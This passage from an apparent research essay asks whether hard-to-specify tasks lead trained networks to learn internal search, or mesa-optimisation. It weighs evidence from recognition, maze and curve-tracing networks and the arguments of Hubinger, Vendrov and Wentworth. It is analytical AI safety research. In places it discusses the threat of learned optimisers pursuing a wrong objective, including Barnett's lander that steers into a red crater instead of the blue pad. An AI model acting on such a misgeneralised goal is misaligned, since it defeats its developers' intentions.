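The method also scaled badly. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, it classified only 54 percent correctly, compared with about 94 percent for the undamaged ResNet in Veit and colleagues' experiments.

### Whether the digit classifier counts as learned optimisation

In an online discussion of the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, one commenter called the digit classifier a mesa-optimiser that had replaced an ordinary feedforward classifier, and said its results were better and far more human-like. The commenter added that the human brain also relies heavily on generative models, and expected future systems to approach "100% mesa-optimizers", with feedforward networks becoming rare.

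Another commenter disagreed for two reasons. First, a mesa-optimiser would run once on each input, but this system runs ten separate optimisations. Second, the base objective is to label the image correctly, while each of the ten optimisations tries to make one particular digit fit the image, so the objectives are of different types and do not agree even on the training images. This commenter still expected learned optimisation to be common, but did not think the digit classifier was evidence for it.

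The number of optimisations seems a weak reason, because choosing the best z for each digit and then the best digit is the same as searching once for the best pair of digit and z. The point about objectives is stronger, since the search for the best seven continues even when the image plainly shows a one. But the combined search, which also chooses the digit, agrees with the correct labels 99 percent of the time.

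A better reason to exclude the system is that people wrote its search, as they did for HARPY and CRATE. Schott and colleagues programmed the random candidates, the gradient steps and the final comparison. Training affected only the generative models and a few constants.

In a related exchange, a reader asked whether the search has to be learned, or only the objective. The reply was that if programmers write the search, they have more access to and control over the learned objective. In the digit classifier, they know exactly what the program is maximising. This removes much of the worry about learned optimisation.

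### Diffusion models as classifiers

Diffusion models, which many image generators use, made analysis by synthesis work on photographs. Developers add random noise to a picture and train a network to estimate that noise, often giving it a description of the picture as well. To generate a new picture, the network starts from noise and removes it in many steps.

Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, turned such networks into classifiers without further training. They add noise to a photograph and have the network estimate the noise once for each possible category. The right category should help it most, so the program picks

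c* = argmin average ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, c)‖².

Here ε is the noise, xₜ is the photograph with noise at level t, and ε̂ is the network's estimate of that noise when the description names category c. The average is over many samples of noise at different levels.

The error varies a lot between noise samples, which can easily hide the difference between two similar dog breeds. Li and colleagues therefore use the same samples for every category. For a photograph of a Great Pyrenees, the difference between the errors for "Great Pyrenees" and "Samoyed" varied much less than the errors themselves.

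The program also saves time by eliminating categories in rounds. On a test with 37 breeds of cat and dog, it tries every breed 25 times, keeps the best five and tries each of those another 225 times. This takes 2,050 runs of the network instead of the 9,250 needed to try every breed 250 times. This procedure is a search in the fuller sense, because early results determine which candidates get more computation.

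Even so, classifying one pet photograph took 18 seconds on a powerful graphics card, and classifying an ImageNet photograph, which has 1,000 possible categories, took about 1,000 seconds. The method needs a lot of computation but not a long chain of steps. Li and colleagues point out that enough hardware could run all the evaluations at the same time, in about the time of a single forward pass.

The fairest comparison is between networks trained only on ImageNet. The table gives the percentage of photographs each network classified correctly. ImageNet-A contains photographs that an ordinary ResNet-50 got wrong, and ObjectNet has photographs of household objects in unusual positions.

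| Classifier | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 77.7 | 4.7 | 39.1 |
| Best vision transformer tested | 81.2 | 20.8 | 39.9 |
| Diffusion classifier | 79.1 | 30.2 | 33.9 |

The diffusion classifier ran its network 250 times per category, or 250,000 times per photograph, and was slightly less accurate on ImageNet than a transformer that runs once per photograph. It was much more accurate than the transformer on ImageNet-A but less accurate on ObjectNet. Li and colleagues suggest that it may do well on ImageNet-A partly because it makes different mistakes from the ResNet whose errors were used to select that dataset's photographs.

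Comparing descriptions in this way also helped with word order. In the Winoground test, a program has to match two pictures with two captions that use the same words, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". The diffusion classifier succeeded on 38.5 percent of examples, compared with 33.0 percent for the best one-pass network tested. Guessing succeeds on 25 percent, and people succeed on 89.5 percent.

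Jaini and colleagues tested generative classifiers on Geirhos and colleagues' shape-versus-texture test. A classifier based on Google's Imagen classified images by shape rather than texture 99 percent of the time, slightly more often than people do on average. Its mistakes were also more like people's than those of any other model in the comparison. But on a wider set of distorted images, it was right 71 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for a very large one-pass transformer.

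A generative classifier can also show what each reading of an ambiguous picture implies. Jaini and colleagues gave several image generators the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. The generators produced a right-facing rabbit when the description mentioned a rabbit and a left-facing duck when it mentioned a duck, which matches how people see the drawing. Nobody has shown that ordinary classifiers represent rival readings in this way.

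Search is probably not the only reason for the strong preference for shape. Jaini and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on images with the kind of noise that diffusion models use, and its preference for shape rose from 21 to 57 percent, even though it still needed only one forward pass. When they also added noise to the test images, the preference rose to 78 percent, but accuracy on distorted images fell from 57 to 43 percent.

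In 2025, Alexander Li, Ananya Kumar and Deepak Pathak reported that generative classifiers did better than earlier methods on five standard tests with unfamiliar images or text. They argued that a generative model has to learn everything about how a category looks, while an ordinary classifier can stop at whichever feature separates the categories most easily. On this account, much of the generative classifier's advantage comes from training, even if it needs many runs of the network to use what it has learned.

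### Hard images take the brain longer

People can recognise some things so quickly that there is little time for repeated processing. In 1996, Simon Thorpe, Denis Fize and Catherine Marlot showed people unfamiliar photographs for 20 milliseconds each and asked them to respond only if they saw an animal. They were right about 94 percent of the time. Within about 150 milliseconds of a photograph appearing, electrical activity at the front of the head differed between photographs with and without animals. Signals have to pass through many stages in that time, so Thorpe and colleagues concluded that the processing probably runs mostly in one direction.

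The brain also has many connections that carry signals back to earlier stages, and recognising harder images seems to depend on them. Kohitij Kar and colleagues (2019) looked for images that people and monkeys recognised much better than a feedforward network did. They compared these with images that were about as easy for people and monkeys but that the network could also recognise.

Kar and colleagues recorded from the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway. When images were hard for the network, the activity there was enough to identify the object only about 30 milliseconds later than for the other images. Feedforward networks also predicted this later activity poorly. In 2021, Kar and James DiCarlo temporarily silenced part of the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, which sends signals back to the visual areas. This made the later activity less informative and harmed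 recognition, especially of images that normally take longer.

Both sets of images showed the same ten kinds of object. A rule for recognising dogs is equally hard to write whether the dog is easy or difficult to see, so differences in how hard the task is to specify cannot explain the extra 30 milliseconds.

The extra processing could use signals from later stages to fill in hidden parts of an object, without a search that compares rival answers. Kar and colleagues also found that very deep feedforward networks predicted the later activity better than shallower ones, which suggests that extra layers can partly replace a loop.

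### Tracing curves and solving mazes

When a page is covered in tangled curves and two of the ends are marked with dots, most people have to follow the curve from one dot to tell whether the other dot is on it. Experiments since the 1980s have found that this takes longer when the route along the curve is longer, even if the straight-line distance between the dots is the same.

A programmer can write a program for this in a few lines, at least if the curves are solid and do not cross. The program spreads marks outwards from one dot, as in the earlier maze example, but along dark pixels. If the marks reach the other dot, the two are connected.

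Following a curve by moving a mark along it with a 3×3 filter is easy to write but takes many steps. The filter can move the mark only one pixel at a time, so a 200-pixel curve takes about 200 layers, or one layer that runs 200 times. A network could use fewer steps by joining short pieces of the curve into longer ones. If the pieces double in length each round, 8 rounds are enough for 200 pixels, because 2⁸ is 256, but each round requires a more complicated calculation.

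In 2018, Drew Linsley and colleagues turned this into a test called Pathfinder, which uses dashed curves among distracting dashes. A network with a single recurrent layer matched or beat all the feedforward networks they tried, including some with far more weights. Ordinary networks did worse as the curves became longer.

Some of this difficulty may come from how the networks were trained. The Long Range Arena, a 2020 set of tests for networks that process long sequences, included a version of Pathfinder that presented each image as a sequence of 16,384 pixels. None of the transformers in the original comparison did better than guessing. But in 2023, Ido Amos, Jonathan Berant and Ankit Gupta found that ordinary transformers did far better on these tests if they first learned to fill in missing parts of the same data. These transformers used no loop, so a single-pass network's failure to learn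 a task does not show that the task requires more than one pass.

Repeated processing helps more clearly with mazes. Arpit Bansal, Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues (2022) trained a recurrent network on pictures of mazes measuring 9 by 9 squares. When its loop ran for longer, the network could solve most mazes of 59 by 59 squares. Earlier versions had become worse if the loop ran for too long, so the researchers gave the network the original maze again at every step and changed the training to make it depend less on the number of steps.

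The maze-solving network is closer to learned optimisation than the digit classifier is. The researchers built the loop, but training produced a calculation that was useful to repeat. That calculation is not necessarily a search, since a network can solve a maze without comparing routes, by blocking off dead ends until only the correct route remains.

### Looking again at small details

Some pictures need a second look because the first one loses information. Many systems shrink large photographs before processing them. If a system reduces a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,000, letters 20 pixels high on a distant sign become 5 pixels high. Further processing of the smaller picture can't recover the lost detail, so the system has to go back to the original to read the sign.

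In 2023, Penghao Wu and Saining Xie made a test called V* from 191 questions about small details in large photographs. People answered about 99 percent correctly, while OpenAI's GPT-4V, which answers questions about images, got about 55 percent right. Wu and Xie built a system that uses a language model's general knowledge to guess where an object might be, such as a phone on a desk, and then searches the photograph part by part. It answered about 75 percent correctly.

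Later systems make such choices as part of their reasoning. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that o3, which can crop, enlarge and rotate a picture while it works on a question, scored 95.7 percent on V*. The earlier o1, which also reasoned at length but could not manipulate the picture, scored about 70 percent, so much of the improvement probably came from seeing more detail.

Mini-o3 (2025) was limited to six rounds of looking at an image during training, but it could continue for dozens of rounds afterwards, and its accuracy improved as the number of rounds rose. In January 2026, Google reported that letting its own model, Gemini 3 Flash, write and run code to inspect images improved its results by 5 to 10 percent on most vision tests.

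These systems can search in the ordinary sense of looking for something, and sometimes in the stricter sense of comparing candidates. A model compares candidates when it inspects several parts of a photograph, judges which is most likely to contain the answer and enlarges that part. If it goes straight to the right corner and enlarges it, it takes an extra step but doesn't search in the stricter sense.

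### Which tasks gain from repeated processing

In the tasks above, repeated processing does not help most where people cannot write a procedure. It should if search were most useful for tasks that nobody can specify.

| Task | Can people write a procedure? | Gain from search or repeated processing |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising clear digits and photographs | No | Little or none |
| Recognising digits under attack | No | Large for some attacks |
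| Recognising objects in harder images | No | Some, at least in primates |
| Tracing solid curves | Yes | Large for long curves |
| Solving mazes | Yes | Large for big mazes |
| Finding small details in large photographs | Only for where to look | Large |

The gain from search or repeated processing seems to depend on how many steps rely on earlier ones and on whether a first look loses information. In a maze, whether a turn is useful depends on what lies far beyond it, but a network can recognize a dog in a clear photograph by adding up the evidence from separate patches, as a BagNet does.

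These few tasks are not a fair sample, because researchers often chose them expecting repeated processing to help. They cannot show that difficulty of specification is unrelated to the value of search. But they do show that search can help with tasks that are easy to specify and add little to tasks that are hard to specify.

A network also won't necessarily learn to search just because its task benefits from search. *Medical Image Registration*, an essay on aligning medical scans, describes a task where people can write down the criterion. A good alignment makes the two scans similar without distorting either one too irregularly. A network with no special structure can learn to do this, but developers get better results by building in the repetition themselves, so that the network adjusts the scan in several steps and receives the adjusted scan each time.

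Ordinary training can change a classifier's weights but cannot make it loop, let alone run 250,000 extra times per photograph, so it could produce only a much smaller search. The success of built-in search is therefore some evidence that a learned search would be useful, but little evidence about whether training would produce one.

A model may not learn to look at an image again even when developers give it tools for doing so. Alex Su and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Pixel Reasoner to zoom in on images. They found that it tended not to use its new tools because it was initially better at reasoning in words, so they first trained it on examples of zooming and then rewarded it for using the tools. DeepEyes (2025) received a bonus during training when it used its zoom tool and then answered correctly.

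## Why a long specification does not imply search

A program's length does not determine how long it takes to run. A programmer can write a maze solver in a few lines, but the program may take many steps to find a route. Nobody can write the rules for recognising a dog, yet a trained network can recognise one in a single pass. The inference from hard-to-specify tasks to search overlooks this difference. Having too many rules to write out makes a task hard to specify, but it does not show that the task needs the running time that search uses.

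### Program length and running time

The description length of a task, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that does it, usually measured in bits. It does not depend on how long that program takes to run. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* notes that, for certain strings of symbols, many of the shortest programs take longer to run than any limit a computer could calculate in advance.

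Sorting is a simple example. Ivan Vendrov suggests in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* that the shortest sorting program is probably bogosort, which keeps shuffling a list at random and checking it until it is in order. Sorting ten different items this way takes 10! (3,628,800) shuffles on average. For twenty items, a computer that did a billion shuffles a second would take about 77 years on average. Merge sort, which sorts each half of the list separately and then combines them, takes a few more lines of code and sorts twenty items with fewer than 70 comparisons.

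Bogosort is a search because it generates candidate orders and tests each one, whereas merge sort builds a single order directly. Someone who looked only for the shortest sorting program would probably end up with a search like bogosort, even though sorting doesn't require search.

Leonid Levin proposed a measure that counts both length and time. As *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) defines it, the cost of producing an output with program p is

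|p| + log t,

where |p| is the program's length and t is its running time. Suppose that bogosort is 200 bits long and merge sort 500 bits. (These lengths are invented, and the logarithm is to base 2.) For ten items, bogosort takes about 36 million steps and costs 225, while merge sort takes about 100 steps and costs 507. For a hundred items, bogosort costs 731 and merge sort about 511.

Doubling a program's running time adds only as much to Levin's measure as one extra bit of program. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, a closely related way of assigning probabilities to outputs, also penalises both program length and running time. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) explains this prior with a monkey that types programs at random. The monkey has to type a maximum running time before the program, and a program that overruns produces nothing. Similarly,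 a network with a fixed number of layers has to give its answer after the last layer.

### Where different tasks fall

The table sorts some tasks by the length of the program they need and by whether a fast program can do without search.

| | Short program | Long program |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast without search** | Sorting | Large lookup table, face recognition |
| **Seems to need search** | General mazes, satisfiability | Perhaps seating guests at a wedding |

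A table that gives the owner of every eight-digit phone number could have 100 million rows, and no rule would produce the names from the digits. A program containing the table would therefore be very long, but a computer could go straight to the right row. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model of this kind, which learns the output for each input independently, can never be a mesa-optimiser.

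Face recognition also seems to need a long specification but no search. FaceNet's 140 million weights take up about 560 megabytes at 32 bits each. This is an upper limit on the description length, since a shorter program might work as well. The network does the same amount of arithmetic for every photograph, and most of its weights encode what it learned about faces in training.

Satisfiability is the problem of choosing true or false for each of several variables so that a list of conditions holds. For example, "A or B" and "not A or C" both hold if A and C are true. A program that tries every combination is very short, but 30 variables have more than a billion combinations. Good solvers avoid trying most of them, though nobody knows a method that is fast on every problem. Mazes are easier, because search time grows roughly in proportion to the number of squares.

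Some satisfiability problems don't need this kind of search. If every condition has only two parts, a program can treat each one as a pair of implications. "A or B" means that if A is false, B must be true, and if B is false, A must be true. The program can follow these implications and quickly check whether they contradict each other.

Seating 60 wedding guests at six tables of ten so that they enjoy themselves is hard to specify and likely to need search. Nobody can write down what makes people get on, and there are about 5 × 10³⁹ ways to seat them. Moving one guest also affects two tables, so a planner can't settle each seat separately. The task may not need search, though, because simple rules such as keeping families together might work well enough.

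A task can be hard for people to specify even if it has a short description, since a short program can also be hard to find. But a long description would explain why rules for recognition kept needing more exceptions.

### A game that seems to need search

In the online discussion of the 2019 paper, one commenter claimed that heuristics alone could reach any level of performance. Another replied with a game in which heuristics seem unable to replace search. The game starts with an empty string. On each turn, a player adds "A" or "B" to the end, and the program replaces the result with its SHA-256 hash. Player 1 wins if the first bit of the string is 1 after ten turns.

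SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into 256 random-looking bits. Changing one letter of the text changes about half of the bits, in no pattern that anyone has found. Two positions that look almost the same therefore lead to unrelated results, so a player can't learn to recognise promising positions.

From an empty string, there are only 2¹⁰ (1,024) possible sequences of moves, so a network could memorise the best ones. The commenter also suggested a one-player version that starts from a random string, which would have far too many starting positions to memorise if the string had 256 bits.

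Someone who plays the one-player version without calculating anything wins half the time. A player who starts calculating only after the seventh turn, and then checks all eight possible endings, loses only if all eight final strings begin with 0, which has a 1 in 2⁸ chance, or about 0.4 percent. Checking the endings takes 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 hashes, so even a short search helps a great deal here.

A network would not necessarily learn this search. SHA-256 takes at least 64 rounds of calculation, each depending on the one before, so a network with a few dozen layers would probably struggle to look even one turn ahead. A partly learned hash function would also do little to guide gradient descent, because a hash with one early mistake is as useless as a random guess.

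The first commenter accepted the objection and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but admitted they did not yet know how to define these. They later said they were no longer sure that a network couldn't learn the one-player version.

The game is very easy to specify because its rules fit in a short paragraph. It seems to call for search because experience with one position doesn't help with the next. With photographs, however, what a network learns about fur from one picture of a dog helps it recognize other dogs, and cats too.

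### When search makes a program shorter

One of Hubinger and colleagues' arguments for learned search is about compression. Some tasks require a very complex policy, but training tends to favour simple ones, so a network could store a method for finding good actions instead of the actions themselves. Chess, for example, has an enormous number of positions, but a single strategy, tree search guided by heuristics, works well in all of them.

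Their clearest example is a network that only has to solve one maze. It could memorise the turns, or it could learn a general method for solving mazes. Suppose that each turn takes one bit to store and a general solver takes 2,000 bits (both figures are invented). Memorising gives the shorter program for a maze with 500 turns, but the solver is shorter for one with 10,000. If training strongly favours short programs, it might therefore produce a network that can solve any maze, even though it was trained on only one.

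This saving depends on the objective. A program that searches has to contain the search procedure, a test for good answers and whatever it needs to predict the results of its choices. Search makes the program shorter only if

L(search) + L(test) + L(predictions) < L(direct rules),

where L is the length of each part. In chess, the test for checkmate and the rules for moving the pieces are short, while direct rules for every position would be very long. The maze solver's test is even shorter, since it only has to check whether a route reaches the exit.

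A program that recognised Maria by search would need a test for whether a photograph shows Maria. That test would have to cover different angles, lighting and hairstyles, so it would contain nearly everything a direct recogniser contains. If the test took a billion bits and the search procedure another thousand, the complete program would be slightly longer than the test alone. The compression argument therefore gives no reason to expect search in face recognition, and counts slightly against it.

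A long test can still be much shorter than direct rules for finding an answer. For the wedding, a planner could test seating plans against a list of how well each of the 1,770 pairs of guests gets on. A list of the best seating plan for every possible set of relationships would be vastly longer. By contrast, testing whether a photograph shows Maria involves most of the steps needed to recognise her.

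Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on description length to favour mesa-optimisers. They expect a penalty on running time to disfavour them, because it encourages training to work out heuristics in advance instead of leaving the optimisation to the trained network. They also conjecture, in what they call speculation, that a circuit of simple logic gates cannot be a mesa-optimiser if it solves a problem with the fewest possible gates or the shortest possible chain of gates.

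### Diverse environments

Hubinger and colleagues also argue that search becomes more useful as a system has to handle more varied situations. Fixed heuristics have to work in every situation, while a search only has to find a good action for the current one.

They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the number of policies still under consideration. Ten bits would narrow 1,024 policies down to one. Suppose the training process has P bits to spend and the environment has N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. If the trained network searches, it contributes x bits in each situation, and producing a network that can do this costs training f(x) bits. Training divides the rest of its bits among the N situations, so the total for each one is

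(P − f(x))/N + x.

Their model assumes that training picks the x that makes this total as large as possible.

Take P = 1,000 and f(x) = 10x. These values are invented. The total becomes

1,000/N + x(1 − 10/N),

so more search increases it only if N is greater than 10. Training can't spend more than 1,000 bits, so x can't exceed 100.

| Situations (N) | Bits per situation without search | Bits per situation with x = 100 |
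|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 50 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 100 |

The threshold in this example depends only on how much of P each bit of search uses, so a larger P would not change it. But a network may gain nothing from a search until most of the procedure is in place, which Hubinger and colleagues recognise as an obstacle for gradient descent. If the first bit of search used an extra 500 bits of P, for example, x could be at most 50, and search would help only if N were greater than 20.

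N is the number of situations that need completely different policies. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training photographs, but they don't need completely different policies, so they don't make N enormous. One set of weights handles all of them, and a change that helps with one photograph often helps with others. Networks can also classify new photographs, which would be impossible if each one needed its own policy. If the labels were random, a network would have to memorise each photograph separately, and Hubinger and colleagues expect little benefit from compression in a case like that.

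The same reasoning makes it hard to say what N is for mazes. Every maze has its own route, but one maze-solving procedure works for all of them, so N could be a million or one. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their definition is somewhat vague. To use the model, a researcher has to count the policies that would be necessary without search, which requires already knowing how far fixed rules carry over from one case to another. The model explains why search might be useful for tasks where fixed rules don't carry over, but researchers can't use it to identify those tasks.

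A commenter on the paper also objected to the assumption that f(x) does not depend on the environment. An efficient search needs knowledge of its subject to avoid repeating work already done in training, and this knowledge differs between environments. The reply was that f(x) is not completely independent of the environment, but that environments differ mostly in how much optimisation they need. Another objection was that search carries over to new situations only if a system can work out its options, their consequences and how good those consequences are. A network that misjudges any of these may choose badly however many options it compares.

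### Search under a fixed budget

Vendrov thinks arguments from compression treat networks too much like programs that people write. Programmers prefer short programs because their time is usually worth more than the computer's. Gradient descent adjusts a calculation whose size the developers have already fixed. In his example, the calculation has at most 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results.

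That allows 5 billion operations in total. A network comparing ten candidates could use only 500 million on each. If each candidate depended on the result for the one before, each would also get only five steps. Search would therefore be worthwhile only if choosing between ten rough answers worked better than calculating one answer with all 5 billion operations. For recognition it probably doesn't, because most of the difficulty lies in interpreting the photograph, and each of the ten attempts would have to do that with fewer operations.

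A network also doesn't become smaller when it learns a shorter procedure, since it keeps the same number of weights. Developers often penalise the sum of the squared weights, which is called weight decay when training shrinks the weights a little at each step. Vendrov argues that this favours small weights, which are not the same as short descriptions. Suppose two weights could be either (3, 0) or (2, 2) with equally good results. The penalties are 9 and 8, so weight decay favours (2, 2), even though (3, 0) has only one nonzero weight.

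He makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as finding a way through random mazes. There may be no quicker method than search, so even a weak preference for simplicity could be enough to favor it.

Vendrov also thinks the comparison with human evolution is misleading. Human DNA is much too short to specify every connection in the brain, so evolution had to favour compact instructions, whereas gradient descent sets every weight directly. Hubinger and colleagues describe the same difference by saying that evolution has an "information funnel" that ordinary deep learning lacks.

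### General-purpose heuristics

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, replied in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022) that this argument applies mainly to crude kinds of search. He objected that many people imagine search as "babble and prune", in which a system produces complete plans and throws away the bad ones. People rarely plan like this. Someone who needs groceries first looks for a free hour in the calendar, because time is scarce, and then picks a shop near wherever they will be, rather than comparing thousands of complete shopping trips.

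This method is efficient because it starts with an easier problem that leaves out most of the constraints. The same trick helps with mazes. If a program ignores the walls, the shortest way to the exit is a straight line, and the length of that line is a rough guide to which squares to explore. The A* algorithm adds that length to the number of steps already taken and explores the square with the lowest total first. For example, it explores a square 6 steps from the start and 3 from the exit in a straight line, for a total of 9, before one that is 4 steps from the start and 8 from the exit, for a total of 12.

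Leaving out constraints works for many kinds of problem, so a network wouldn't need separate heuristics for each one. Wentworth expects training on varied problems to favour a few general tools like this. A planner that accepts many goals can also call itself on parts of a problem. For example, to plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can first plan the drive to Sacramento.

Vendrov commented on Wentworth's essay that it had changed his mind substantially, and that general-purpose heuristics were a strong argument for expecting something like A* inside trained networks. He thought planning the parts of a problem the same way as the whole would favour search only in recurrent networks, which can repeat a calculation. He still rejected the argument from compression.

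Wentworth bases that argument on how many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. If a method needs fewer weights, more of the others can vary freely, which makes the method easier for training to find. In a network with 20 weights that can each be on or off, a method that fixes 10 of them leaves 2¹⁰ (1,024) settings that work, while a method that fixes 15 leaves only 32.

Vendrov doubted that large networks have so many spare weights. If they did, he argued, developers should be able to shrink a language model such as GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice performance dropped dramatically after a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, replied that the effect would be large even if only half the weights were spare. He also had preliminary mathematical reasons to think that small weights may correlate with simple descriptions. Vendrov agreed that this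 would matter a great deal if true.

They also use the word "search" differently. By Vendrov's definition, a clever planner that considers only a few candidates is not very search-like. Wentworth defines search as anything that accepts a wide range of goals and returns plans for achieving them. *Searching for Search* concludes that it is unclear what search is, and that researchers have very little idea which algorithms to expect in networks. *clarifying mesa optimization* predicts a messy mixture of heuristics and search-like abilities. Its analogy is a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who relies on heuristics built up over years of play.

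This exchange gives little reason to expect search in recognition networks. Wentworth's argument applies to systems that face many kinds of problems and benefit from breaking them into parts. An object classifier has the same goal for every photograph and doesn't need to plan. His argument applies much better to a system that receives a new goal every day, whether or not anyone can write that goal down.

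### How much one counterexample counts

A recognition network that doesn't search refutes the universal version of the inference but only weakens the cautious one. Bayes' rule shows how much. If S means that a network searches and H means that its task is hard to specify, then

P(S | H) = P(H | S)P(S) / [P(H | S)P(S) + P(H | not S)P(not S)].

Suppose 1,000 trained networks do well at their tasks, and 200 of them search. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Someone who finds the inference convincing might guess that 90 percent of the networks that search have hard-to-specify tasks, compared with 10 percent of the others. Then 260 networks have hard-to-specify tasks, and 180 of those search. The probability that a network with a hard-to-specify task searches is therefore 180/260, or 0.69.

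The guess of 10 percent should rise, because many networks recognise faces, speech and objects, apparently without searching. The guess of 90 percent should fall, because researchers found some of the clearest learned look-ahead in chess and Sokoban, which are easy to specify. Suppose the new guesses are 50 percent for networks that don't search and 60 percent for those that do. Then, of the networks with hard-to-specify tasks, 120 search and 400 don't, so the probability that such a network searches is 120/520, or 0.23.

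Under both sets of guesses, the probability that a network searches is 0.20 before we know its task. Learning that the task is hard to specify raises this to 0.69 under the first set but only to 0.23 under the second. The cautious version is still true under the second set, but it is almost useless for deciding which networks to inspect. It would be false if the two percentages were equal.

Face, speech and object recognition are too similar to count as three independent tests of the cautious version. Networks learn all three from large collections of examples, often with similar layers, and the inputs are natural signals in which nearby pixels or moments of sound are closely related. If one of these tasks doesn't require search, the others probably don't either.

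Counting the three tasks separately can make the evidence look much stronger than it is. Suppose someone gives the cautious version a probability of 50 percent, and each independent counterexample would halve the odds in its favour. Three would reduce the odds from 1:1 to 1:8, or a probability of about 11 percent. If the three tasks are one piece of evidence, the odds fall only to 1:2, or about 33 percent. The right probability is probably somewhere in between, since speech differs from photographs in some ways. A very different task would be a more useful test than a fourth kind of recognition.

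### Bad generalisation without search

Safety researchers worry about search partly because it could make a system good at pursuing the wrong goal. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI safety, argued that a system can do this without searching. He imagined training a program to land a simulated spacecraft on pads that are always red. The program might learn only a few rules. If red ground is to the left, it fires the left thruster at 45 percent and the right one at 50 percent. If red ground is to the right, it swaps these settings. If the red ground is directly below, it fires both at 35 percent.

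Suppose that the real landing pad is blue and a nearby crater is red. The program steers smoothly into the crater. Someone watching might say that it was trying to reach red ground. The program never compares possible actions or represents an objective, so a researcher who looked inside it for a misaligned objective would not find one.

Barnett thought that much more capable systems could work in the same way, by recognising the situation and choosing a suitable routine. Some of the routines might be searches, such as one for finding the fastest route to Paris, but the system could still fail because the rule for choosing between them was wrong. Hubinger replied that a system probably needs optimisation to become capable enough to pose a serious risk, though he was quite uncertain about this. The lander's three rules could not get it around an obstacle, for example. But Barnett's argument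 also applies to systems that use search, since a simple rule can pick the wrong routine even if that routine is very powerful.

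## Legal rulings and fiction compared with recognition

Mikulik's two examples, judging court cases and writing fiction, differ from recognition in several ways, but only some of these differences affect whether a network would benefit from search.

A recogniser returns a label or a transcript, and people can usually check whether it is right. A legal ruling or a story is a long text whose parts constrain each other, and competent readers disagree about its quality. Length alone matters little, since a speech network can turn a recording into thousands of letters in one forward pass. It can do this because the sound at each moment largely determines which letter to write.

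Constraints between the parts matter more. Suppose chapter 2 of a detective story has the butler dining in London on the night of the murder. The writer can't later make him the murderer without explaining away the dinner, and a writer who never thinks beyond the current sentence could run out of possible murderers. To avoid this, the writer could test each suspect against the clues before continuing, which is a search. The writer could also pick the murderer at the start and make every chapter consistent with that choice, which takes a plan but no comparison of alternatives. Judges work under similar constraints, since the reasons in an opinion have to support the outcome, agree with earlier decisions and make sense in later cases.

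The gap between judging an answer and producing one is also relevant to search. Face recognition has almost no such gap, but many readers can tell that an ending is dull even though they couldn't write a better one. If the same is true inside a network, a test for good endings could be much shorter than rules for writing them, and fiction would be more like the wedding seating plan than like face recognition.

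Disagreement about what makes a legal ruling or a work of fiction good is mainly a problem for specifying the task, because a network might learn any taste or view of the law with or without searching.

### Expertise as recognition

The lesson from perception would carry over easily if expert judgement were a kind of recognition. Herbert Simon, who studied chess players, believed it was, and wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". In his account, a cue in the situation brings back information from memory, and that information provides the answer.

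In 1973, Simon and William Chase showed chess players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master put far more pieces back correctly than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but had almost no advantage when the pieces were placed at random. The master's advantage came from knowing many arrangements of pieces, not from a better memory in general.

The psychologist Gary Klein found something similar when he interviewed fire commanders. They rarely compared courses of action. They recognised the kind of fire, thought of one response and imagined carrying it out. If they foresaw a problem, they adjusted the response or moved on to another. This involves only a little search, of the kind Kanade's face program did when it accepted the first satisfactory result.

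Klein generally trusted experts' intuition, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting its errors. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that the quality of an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had the chance to learn its regularities. A fire commander soon sees whether the fire goes out, but a judge rarely finds out whether a different sentence would have been better, so judges' intuitions may deserve less trust. These conditions help to decide whether to trust judges, but not whether judges search, because recognition can produce bad intuitions as easily as good ones.

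It is also unclear how far the findings about chess and firefighting apply to long written work. Judges and novelists often have months instead of minutes, and they revise their drafts.

### Simple formulas and expert judgement

A separate line of research found that simple calculations can match experts. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas, on questions such as whether a prisoner would break parole. The formulas did at least as well as the clinicians in nearly all the studies.

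Lewis Goldberg (1970) built formulas that imitated experts' judgements. Twenty-nine psychologists had judged from the personality test scores of 861 patients whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the scores that best matched their judgements. On average, the psychologists' judgements had a correlation of 0.28 with the patients' actual diagnoses, and the formulas had a correlation of 0.31.

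A copy can be more accurate than the original because people are inconsistent. A psychologist who is tired or distracted may judge the same scores differently on Monday and Friday, while a formula always gives the same answer. If everything in a psychologist's answers that the formula misses is random noise, then

accuracy of psychologist = accuracy of formula × agreement between them,

where all three are correlations. An agreement of 0.9 would then turn the formula's 0.31 into the psychologist's 0.28.

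Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that the exact weights hardly mattered. On the same patients, formulas with random weights of the correct sign averaged 0.30, and a formula with equal weights reached 0.34.

A weighted sum does not compare alternatives, so these results show directly that a program can match some expert judgements without search. But the formulas only reproduced a choice between two labels, using test scores that people had already prepared, and could not have produced a report explaining a diagnosis. The results support transfer to tasks that end in a verdict, but provide little evidence about tasks that end in a long text.

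### Predicting a vote and writing an opinion

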